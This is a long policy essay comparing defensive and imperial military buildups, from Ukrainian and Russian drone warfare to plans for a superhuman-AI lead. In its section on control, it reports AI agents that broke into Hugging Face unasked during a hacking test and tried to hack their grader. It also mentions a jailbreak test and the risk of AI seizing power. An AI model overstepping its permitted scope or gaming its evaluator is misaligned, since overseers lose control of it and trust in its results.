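CSIS found that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. This roughly matches the midpoints of those ranges, at which an army needs about 6.7 drones per hit without the guidance and 1.3 with it. The guidance therefore saves money if it costs less than four times as much as the drone. A manufacturer told the Kyiv Independent of a similar increase in one brigade, from 20% to 80%. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that the first ten launches with the same company's module all hit, but ten launches are weak evidence, since a system that hits 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of hitting ten times in a row.

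All these numbers come from makers and users, and no outsider has measured the rates. One soldier told Euromaidan Press that the technology was "raw, unfinished" and lost vehicles on uneven ground. By July 2026 the software had improved or spread enough that *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) concluded it had largely solved the jamming problem.

### Finding the way without satellites

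Drones that fly further also have to navigate, and jammers can drown out satellite positioning signals over large areas. A drone can estimate its position from its own speed and turns, but the errors add up. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the drone will be 2 km off course after 200 km. It can correct itself by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, or the rise and fall of the land with a stored map. At that rate of drift, a correction every 10 km would keep the error to about 100 m. These tasks do not need powerful computers, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains, so they suit cheap drones.

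Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet drones, which can fly over 200 km, against targets in Russia in three months of 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Near the target, software like that in FPV drones takes over, and the Hornet can detect, follow and attack it without human control. It is an autonomous weapon if crews let it do all three without approving the target, but it is unclear how often they do. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainians still made every decision to attack.

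### How long each lead lasted

When Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, its troops first identified and jammed the radio frequencies that Russian drones used, according to Oncea's *Russia Turns To Fiber Optic Drones, Ukraine Looks For Response* (2025). Russia responded with fibre-optic drones, which jammers cannot stop. Russian sources date the first combat use of one model to 13 August 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* dates the earliest fibre-optic drones to spring 2024 and adds that Kyiv at first saw no need for its own.

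This mistake hurt Ukraine in Kursk, where its forces depended on a single supply road and the new drones attacked the trucks on it. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) found that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia. Ukraine withdrew in March 2025. By the middle of that year, Ukrainian companies were making fibre-optic drones in quantity, and the government soon approved more than 80 models, one of which could fly about 40 km. Neither side has found a complete defence. Soldiers use shotguns and physical barriers, and Ukraine also tries to detect the drones by heat and sound (Euromaidan Press, *Russia’s fiber-optic drones dodge jamming*).

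A similar contest took place over Ukraine's cities. Russia attacks them with long-range Shahed-type drones, an Iranian design it now builds itself. In 2025 it flew them higher, out of reach of machine guns, and mixed in cheap decoys to use up Ukraine's missiles, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). Varenikova (2026) reported that Ukraine began launching remotely piloted interceptor drones in August 2025 and from November used AI to guide some of them on their final approach. A Ukrainian charity says its interceptors cost less than $2,000 each, a small fraction of the price of a Shahed.

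Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, which are harder to catch. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch 6,500 of them in November 2026 alone (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief says his forces stop 80% of them. If both figures are right, about 1,300 would get through that month, but the share can vary widely between attacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* found that as few as 5% of the drones in some large attacks hit anything, but 45% did on 11 December 2025. Ukraine has since approved a faster interceptor.

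| Advantage | Who had it first | The other side's answer | Rough length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drones | Russia, August 2024 | Ukraine made its own in quantity by mid-2025 | 10 months |
| Interceptor drones | Ukraine, August 2025 | Russia used many more jet-powered drones by autumn 2026 | About a year |
| Drone strikes on supply routes far behind the front | Russia, January 2026 | Ukraine did the same to Russian convoys from spring 2026 | A few months |

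Russia could not keep up its own strikes on supply routes, partly because they depended on the American satellite network Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russia's search for a replacement.

### Russia's own programme

Russia has adapted nearly as quickly as Ukraine. The Molniya, a drone made of foam and plywood, started in volunteers' garages and first appeared in combat in May 2024. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) explains that the state paid for mass production only after the design had worked in battle. The simplest version cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets. By 2026 every mass-produced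 Molniya had basic guidance for its final approach to the target. Russian engineers wrote their own software instead of copying Ukraine's, which was encrypted and which CSIS had expected to be much harder to copy than the hardware.

Russia's defence ministry used a similar method with people. In August 2024 it created Rubicon, which absorbed some of the best volunteer drone units and both fights and trains other soldiers. Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone crews, antennas and supply vehicles. In 2025 Russia made it the core of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. By contrast, Kronshtadt, a company that depended on state contracts, had promised drone swarms since 2021. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded them, and by August 2025 the company was close to bankruptcy.

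The most worrying Russian drone is the V2U, which uses its own camera to search for vehicles and people. Ukrainian specialists found no communication equipment in the V2Us they recovered in October and November 2025, so no operator could have chosen those drones' targets in flight. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. She also describes seven V2Us that left their planned route in May 2025, circled a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. That incident is weaker evidence, because V2Us recovered that June and July still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

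Russia depends on foreign electronics for its drones. American companies designed more than half of the 705 AI-related parts that Bondar examined in recovered drones, and Chinese companies designed less than 9%. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Both figures could be right if Russia buys many American-designed parts through China. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russia's total output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*, but Ukraine may not be a neutral source on its enemy's production.

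### From defence to reach

Ukraine began with weapons that could stop an assault a few kilometres away and now attacks deep inside Russia. Ynet's report *החזית קפואה, המלחמה בוערת* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that an attack hit a Russian refinery every three days on average in the first eight months of 2026. One target was the country's largest refinery, in Omsk, about 2,700 km from Ukraine. Reuters estimated that the autumn attacks had stopped about 30% of Russia's refining.

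Ukraine has very few warships, but its naval drones and missiles pushed most of the Russian Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea in 2023 and helped reopen Ukraine's ports to grain ships. Ukraine has since put American air-to-air missiles on some of its naval drones. In November 2026 it attacked the bridge that links Crimea to Russia with drones and missiles.

These weapons are offensive in the ordinary sense, but Glaser's security seeker may need them when attack is cheaper than defence. On 7 November Russia fired 36 ballistic missiles and Ukraine stopped only four, so hitting the industry that pays for the missiles may work better than trying to shoot them down. The strikes are also coercive, but Ukraine is using them to demand that Russia stop the war, not to decide how Russia is governed.

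The Kursk operation is harder to exclude from the definition of imperial control. Ukraine held Russian land for seven months, saying it wanted a buffer zone and later something to trade in negotiations. It did not annex the land, whereas Russia has formally claimed five Ukrainian regions.

Ukraine's aims explain part of this restraint, but it also lacked the means for anything larger. Russia has more than three times as many people, and nuclear weapons protect it from a serious invasion. CSIS estimates that Ukraine had suffered 525,000 to 625,000 casualties by the summer of 2026. Allies also influence what Ukraine does, though they don't control it. In October President Trump publicly told Zelensky to stop attacking refineries, and Ukraine paused briefly under American pressure, then resumed and hit eight refineries in a week. Restraint would be stronger evidence of Ukraine's motives if the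 country were larger, richer and free of such pressure.

Russia also describes its war as defensive. It demands that any settlement address what it calls the root causes, including NATO's expansion and Ukraine's wish to join, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Nga - Ukraine*. Its conduct fits the claim of defence poorly. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, Russia moved many of its troops from the Finnish border to fight in Ukraine, which a government that feared a NATO invasion would hardly do. It also demands the whole of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, including land it has not captured, as ERR's *Ukraina, USA, EL ja NATO teatasid valmisolekust alustada Venemaaga rahuläbirääkimisi* reported in December. On 4 December, Ukraine, the United States and European governments said they were ready for talks, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

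### How the technology spread

NATO states are now learning from Ukraine as well as arming it. Britain signed an agreement that gives its companies battlefield data for developing drone swarms, and the EU and Ukraine started a drone alliance in September 2026. In July Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones. The drones were for the US Army, whose Drone Dominance Program has bought Ukrainian designs.

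Iran also gained from the war. Russia used Iranian Shaheds in Ukraine, and Iran applied the lessons to drones that it later gave to armed groups in Yemen and Lebanon, as Kempkey and colleagues describe. The Gulf states faced the results when Iran fired thousands of drones at the region in 2026. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Hezbollah had begun to use fibre-optic drones by April 2026, 20 months after Russia used them in Kursk. Sutea reports that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and China's army are adopting them too.

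Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but cartel drone attacks in Mexico had risen from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that armed groups have so far gained skills from the war but little AI. This may change, because the computers that guide drones are cheap and much of the software is public.

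### Whether such wars speed up great-power arms racing

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like this one speed up military competition between the great powers. Armies show within months that new weapons work in combat, and other governments worry that their rivals will adopt them first. If the weapons seem to favour the attacker, or leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, the competition could make war more likely, especially between established rivals such as the United States and China.

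They consider it almost certain that the technology will spread, but only plausible that it will raise the risk of great-power war, perhaps modestly. Much of the spending might have happened anyway. Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, attribute European rearmament partly to doubts about American support for NATO, and American alarm about combat drones to the parade in Beijing. Arms races do not always end in war, and drones may help defenders more than attackers.

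The evidence from Ukraine supports that last objection on the ground, where attackers now gain very little. In the air, attackers still do great damage to cities and refineries. Chinese and American planners are studying both the ground war and the air war. The ground war might make two rivals feel safer, but the bombing of refineries would give them reason to build more long-range drones and to fear a surprise attack.

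### The five answers

For Ukraine:

1. **The threat.** Russia had already invaded and was trying to take more land. No other case has a threat as plain as this.
2. **The growth of aims.** Ukraine moved from stopping assaults to striking Russia's oil industry and briefly holding Russian land. The length of the war and the success of its drones drove this. Its main aim, to survive and recover its territory, stayed the same.
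3. **The lead.** Ukraine probably makes several times as many drones as Russia and led in interceptors for about a year. It remains weak against ballistic missiles.
4. **The rivals' response.** Russia answered most new Ukrainian methods within about a year. Ukraine has no lasting dominance, although it has nearly stopped the Russian advance.
5. **Control over others.** Ukraine controlled part of Kursk for seven months, which meets the letter of the definition. It has not tried to govern or annex Russian land for good, so the buildup as a whole is not imperial.

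For Russia:

1. **The threat.** Russia cited NATO's expansion, but no NATO state was preparing to attack it. Ukrainian strikes are now a real danger, which Russia brought on itself by invading.
2. **The growth of aims.** Russia wanted control over Ukraine before it had a large drone programme. The needs of the war drove the programme, and the state is now making it permanent with a new military branch.
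3. **The lead.** Russia led in fibre-optic drones for about ten months and may have been first to use a fully autonomous drone in combat. It still has a large advantage in ballistic missiles.
4. **The rivals' response.** Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drones and built interceptors against the Shaheds, with money and parts from its allies. Russia does not have lasting dominance.
5. **Control over others.** Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine and demands more, so its buildup is imperial. Infantry, artillery and missiles took most of that land, and drones have helped Russia to hold it.

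## Plans for a decisive lead through superhuman AI

Technological leads in the war between Russia and Ukraine have lasted about a year at most, because each side soon copied or countered what the other built. Some people in the AI industry expect superhuman AI to produce a lead that no rival could copy or counter. They want democracies, led by the United States, to build it first and use the lead for protection. Nobody has built such a system, so the only way to test these plans is to look for evidence on each part of the argument for them.

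The lead these plans describe would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one actor could overpower all others, including nuclear states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, defined it in 2014 as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Most supporters say they want safety, not domination, but an advantage of that size would make either possible.

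### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei would do with the lead

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years over China, partly to prevent an authoritarian state from conquering others. A long lead would also let the United States pause for, say, six months at a dangerous moment to make its systems safer. He also wanted it to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it had done with nuclear technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his proposal that the United States, once clearly winning, offer China a deal. China would accept the rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

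Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the new administration to establish a "historic advantage". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called for policies that could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, although the company expected the contest to continue indefinitely.

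Amodei's emphasis changed in 2026. In June he called for mandatory outside tests and a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to slow down. He proposed starting with outside evaluators inside each company, followed by limits agreed among democracies, and then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law that would require risk assessments and limit how fast AI could take over its own development. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

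Both men therefore want to give up some of the lead for safety, but Amodei now talks much more about doing so. His company would benefit from controls that hold back Chinese competitors, so his argument deserves careful scrutiny. But slower development would cost the company money, so self-interest does not explain the whole plan.

### Whether the lead would grow

Supporters of these plans expect AI to do more and more of the research that produces better AI. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, and a small lead would become a large one. The best evidence for this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March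 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the estimate. The estimate also compares Anthropic with its own past, and Chinese laboratories may be speeding up too, since they can use AI tools that are only months behind.

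Copying can stop a faster laboratory from extending its lead. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one and works twice as fast. In a year it does work that would take the rival 24 months, so its lead grows to 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months at the rival's pace. If the rival can copy each model in three months, the lead stays at three calendar months however long the contest lasts.

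Even a three-month lead could matter. If AI doubled the leader's research speed, the leader would do in three months what took its rival six. At ten times the speed, it would do two and a half years' work. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. He also thought American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their best systems. China would then have the automated researchers as well as their results, so it could speed up too.

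Computing power gives another way to check Anthropic's target. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If better methods and more chips together multiply each side's effective computing power by 12 a year, as in the earlier calculation for chip controls, China would be log 11 / log 12 ≈ 0.97 years behind, or about 12 months, the bottom of the target range. A 24-month lead would require 12², or 144, times as much computing power as China has. Anthropic may be right that AI-assisted research will extend the lead, but that depends on China being unable to copy the results.

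### From better models to better weapons

Aschenbrenner expected superhuman AI to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compared a lead of one to three years with the American advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The comparison overstates what technology alone can achieve, because Iraqi mistakes also contributed to the result and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

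AI can speed up some research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of predicting protein structures. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to match the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached soon afterward. The paper also compares costs in code-breaking, where a team of six mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each idea would cost 30 cents, so AI would be the better buy even if its ideas were a million times less likely to work.

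This works because a computer can easily check the answer. A new way of tracking submarines, by contrast, needs tests at sea, and a new drone needs a factory. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) why people who expect a lead in models to bring military domination pay so little attention to manufacturing, energy and logistics. China is strong in all three. The United States could be a year ahead in designing weapons and still field fewer of them than China.

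Aschenbrenner replies that robots will build the factories as well. They may, but the first robots have to come from existing factories, many of them in China. Cyber weapons are the most likely exception because they need no factories. A lead of a few months in AI could bring a dangerous advantage in hacking long before it brought one in aircraft or missiles.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

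In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in other ways but could not defeat their nuclear forces, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat those forces too. A decisive strategic advantage over Russia or China requires a strategic monopoly.

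Aschenbrenner thought a couple of years' lead would be enough. He expected better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and that the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation.

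Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If a missile shield also stops 90% of those that survive, each weapon has a 0.1% chance of getting through. The chance that none does rises to 74%, which still leaves a 26% chance that the attacker loses at least one city. In practice the failures would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about decoys could spare dozens of weapons at once.

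Fearon's argument is stronger for the next few years than for later ones. Generous and colleagues warn that nuclear forces change slowly. The United States began building its newest class of missile submarine in 2020, expects the first in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. An opponent with fast AI research might find a weakness sooner than the navy could repair it. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, but they pointed out that a country with such a breakthrough would keep it secret. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, which might start a new arms race.

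### The threat of sabotage

Rivals may not wait to find out who is right. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state which built superhuman AI would endanger the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They therefore expect states to deter one another by threatening sabotage, and call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It would work roughly like this:

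1. Each state spies on its rivals' largest AI projects.
2. It announces which projects it would treat as a bid for dominance, and how it would respond.
3. If a rival goes ahead, it starts with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models.
4. If those fail, it may attack the data centres themselves.

Each state expects this and so holds back from the bid. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. They think the leading AI powers are already in such an arrangement.

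Critics doubt that the threat of attack would reliably stop a rival from seeking dominance through AI. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but no single event marks the point at which ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance. A state therefore risks attacking a harmless project or acting only after it has already lost. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. They are also unsure that cyberattacks would stop a determined project. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

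The speed-up at Anthropic is a small test of the scheme. If METR is right, AI has begun to accelerate AI research at a leading American company, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear. Yet no government appears to have threatened a data centre over it. Perhaps China is secretly sabotaging projects, or does not believe that superhuman AI is close. In either case, there is little evidence that states already deter one another like this.

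Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, so fear of a first strike could provoke a preventive attack even if the strike were impossible. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's deal with China, because he would offer it when the United States was clearly winning, which is also when China would have the most reason to attack. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference that it could no longer enforce.

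### Who would control the systems

A state gains nothing from a powerful AI system that does not obey it. Amadori and colleagues identify control as the main disagreement between people who expect superhuman AI to bring dominance and those who expect it to bring extinction. Both groups expect AI to become enormously powerful, but only the first expects its operators to stay in charge.

A recent incident favours caution about these plans, because a leading laboratory lost control of systems much weaker than the ones the plans require. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei noted that they also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. The damage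 was small, and developers can learn from such failures, so the incident does not show that control is impossible.

If a state controls superhuman AI, particular people within that state control it. Aschenbrenner warned that a Chinese dictator could use perfectly obedient robot police to make his rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States in the same way. Aschenbrenner trusts the checks in the American constitution to prevent this, but those checks have always relied partly on soldiers and officials who could refuse an unlawful order, and machines might replace them.

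### Making the advantage permanent

China wore down the American lead in precision weapons within about 20 years. For a lead like the one America held in 1991 to last, something would have to prevent that from happening again. If AI research kept accelerating, rivals might fall further behind each year. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let others build superhuman AI on ordinary, widely available computers. A leader who wanted to stay ahead permanently would then have to stop them from trying.

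Amadori and colleagues describe a scenario in which the leader uses threats or force to shut down every other advanced AI programme. Aschenbrenner prefers an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. But the Soviet Union supported the nuclear rules while keeping its own arsenal, whereas his plan would leave China without the most important weapon of the age. China might agree only because it had no choice.

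The argument has six parts: the lead must grow, it must produce weapons in time, those weapons must defeat nuclear retaliation, rivals must fail to stop the project, the state must keep control of its systems, and the advantage must last. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. These figures are only illustrations. A state could gain a great deal from a lead that fell short of dominance, and the race could do harm even if several of the parts were false.

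### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not in any country's interest, including the winner's. They use AGI to mean AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They list five ways it could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: AI could seize power, people could use it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, rapid change could make societies collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control without the AI ever revolting. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so ruling out one does little to rule out the others.

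They present the racers' view as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4 to a state, mutual restraint 3, racing together 2 and being left behind 0. If any race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster worth −5 to both states, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.2, and the payoffs for racing together and being left behind change in the same way.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
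| **State holds back** | 3 | −1 |
| **State races** | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Holding back is now best if the rival also holds back, and racing is best if the rival races, so the game is again a Stag Hunt. Holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With these payoffs, any risk of disaster above about 11% is enough to produce this change. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion that racing may make sense only against a rival who is certain to race.

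Rendall and colleagues do not think China is certain to race, and American racing could itself persuade China to race. They find little public sign that China is trying to reach superhuman AI first, and add that American chip sales to China suggest Washington has not been racing consistently either. Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper, so the two papers do not support the case independently. Rendall and colleagues rely on public evidence, and a government that was racing would have reasons to hide it. China's stated goal of technological dominance also counts against their reading.

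Supporters of a lead have several replies. Aschenbrenner thinks any treaty would collapse because each side would fear the other was about to break it and win. Anthropic argues that a close race would put more pressure on companies and governments to neglect safety. It points out that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The test is good evidence about misuse, but weak evidence about which country's future systems would escape control.

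Sarah Kreps, a political scientist outside the industry, also defends speed. She argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed makes companies cut corners on safety and security. His objection seems stronger, because a competitive race gives each side good reasons to be secretive rather than open.

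The best argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time for safety work, so its strength depends on how long the lead is. American models are about six to nine months ahead of China's. A six-month pause of the kind Aschenbrenner suggested would use up most or all of that, and if China could copy each model within three months, it would catch up halfway through the pause. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. That is longer than the lead, so his plan works only if chip controls slow China by a similar amount or China also agrees to slow down.

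Neither government has taken up his plan. In late September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). About a week later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American hegemony, as Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

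That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei proposes cooperation and stricter chip controls in the same plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports the controls but thinks Amodei's adversarial framing does harm. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company that races to set a good example also encourages others to race. A hotline and a dialogue are modest steps, but they show that the two governments can agree on something while competing.

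### The five answers, as predictions

1. **The threat.** American officials and companies will go on citing China, and its military ambitions are real. The claim that China is racing to superhuman AI has weaker support, but American attempts to win could make it true.
2. **The growth of aims.** The aims will probably grow from staying ahead to stopping others from catching up, because a permanent lead requires it. Fear of a final defeat would be the main cause, and companies that profit from the race would reinforce it.
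3. **The lead.** The United States will probably stay less than two years ahead in models, with its largest military advantage in cyber operations. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power is unlikely in the next few years. It would become more likely if AI research sped up many times over and China could not copy the results.
4. **The rivals' response.** China will copy, steal and build its own chips, and both China and Russia will make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. Secret sabotage is more likely than an open attack on a data centre. These responses will probably prevent lasting dominance, unless the leader's AI improves too fast for them to work.
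5. **Control over others.** A leader that shut down other countries' AI programmes by force or threats would be building an empire by the definition used here, even if it did so to prevent a catastrophe. A lead that it used only to deter attacks and make its own systems safer would not meet the definition.

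## Which conditions separate defensive from imperial buildups

The table gives the answers to the five questions for all eight cases. Ukraine and Russia have separate rows because their answers differ so much. The last row contains predictions because nobody has built superhuman AI.

| Buildup | Threat | How the aims grew | Largest lead | What ended or limits the lead | Control over others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
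| American nuclear weapons, 1945–72 | Real, sometimes overstated | From beating Germany to superiority over the Soviet Union | Sole owner for four years | Soviet ability to retaliate | Little |
| American precision weapons | Real until 1991 | From stopping Soviet tanks to dominating regional opponents | About 20 years | Chinese missiles, then cheap drones | Occupation of Iraq |
| American military AI | China, a strong rival | From sorting video to "dominance" | Targeting on a scale few can match | Chinese models and drones | Capture of Venezuela's president |
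| Chinese military AI | American forces nearby; Taiwanese independence threatens a claim, not survival | From keeping American forces away to global reach | Small drones | American forces and their allies | Limited, over the Philippines and Vietnam |
| American chip controls | Partly military, partly economic | From military users to a whole country | Six to nine months in models | Renting, copying and Chinese chips | None by force |
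| Israel | Severe | From interception to destroying Hamas | Large over all its neighbours | Enemies that disperse and keep fighting | Much of Gaza |
| Ukraine | Invasion | From stopping assaults to striking refineries | About a year, in interceptor drones | Jet-powered Russian drones | Part of Kursk for seven months |
| Russia | Weak | Already large before the drones | Ten months, in fibre-optic drones | Ukrainian copies | About a fifth of Ukraine |
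| Plans for superhuman AI | China, though it may not be racing | Probably from staying ahead to stopping others | Probably under two years | Copying, sabotage and safer nuclear forces | Depends on the holder |

Every state could point to a threat, usually a real one. Every state's aims also grew, except Russia's, which were large before it had many drones. These similarities cannot explain why the buildups ended so differently. Excluding superhuman AI, five buildups gave a state some control over others: American precision weapons, American military AI, and the buildups of China, Israel and Russia. The American nuclear buildup and the chip controls did not, and Ukraine's drones did so only during its months in Kursk.

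The size of a country's military lead does not explain whether its buildup is defensive or imperial either. In 1960 the United States had about 12 warheads for every Soviet one and could do little with them. Russia has never led Ukraine in any kind of drone for more than about a year, yet it occupies a large part of Ukraine.

### Six candidate conditions

The absence of a near and real threat is a useful warning sign that a buildup may be imperial, but the presence of one is little reassurance. A state with a definite danger to deal with should know when it has done enough. Ukraine fits this idea, though it could not occupy Russia even if it wanted to. The US invasion of Iraq also fits, since it came 12 years after the Soviet threat had disappeared. Israel does not fit. It suffered one of the worst attacks in its history and responded by taking control of the territory the attack came from.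 A near threat can make control more tempting because the army can reach its source.

An open-ended aim is a better sign of a long arms race than of an empire. The nuclear buildup had no clear stopping point for most of its history, and it was not imperial. Russia has named the Ukrainian regions it claims, so its aim has a limit, but that aim is still conquest. Hegseth's memo and the policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in chips set no level that counts as enough. By contrast, the ABM Treaty allowed 100 interceptors at each site, and Replicator was supposed to field thousands of drones to offset China's larger forces.

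**A buildup is more likely to stay defensive when the state's forces cannot reach or hold foreign ground.** Holding land in Iraq, Gaza and occupied Ukraine took soldiers, even where AI or precision bombs helped. Nuclear weapons and export controls cannot hold land, and neither buildup became imperial. A state can still coerce a weaker one without occupying it. NATO drove Serbian forces out of Kosovo with an air campaign, and American forces seized Venezuela's president in a raid. The condition applies to all of a state's forces together. Iron Dome cannot occupy land, but the Israeli army can, and a state can more easily send its army abroad when its cities are well protected.

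**Rivals' ability to balance** is the condition that fits the cases best, provided it refers to the state under pressure and not to the strongest rival. Iraq, Gaza, Venezuela, Vietnam and the Philippines could not do serious damage to the states that coerced them. The Soviet arsenal protected the Soviet Union but not the government of Guatemala. Russia looks like an exception because Ukraine has resisted it for years, but Moscow seems to have expected a quick victory in 2022.

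A buildup is less likely to become lasting dominance when rivals can balance against it. This is partly true by definition, because a state that can resist is harder to control. But balancing can also prolong an arms race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Rivals in that position have good reason to keep racing.

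**Domestic groups that gain from growth** existed in nearly all the cases, including the defensive ones, so their presence is a poor predictor of control. Rivalry among the American armed services helped produce an enormous arsenal but not an empire, and Nvidia lobbied to loosen chip export controls. The influence of Ukraine's drone makers will be easier to judge after the war, when the country will need fewer drones but the makers will still want orders.

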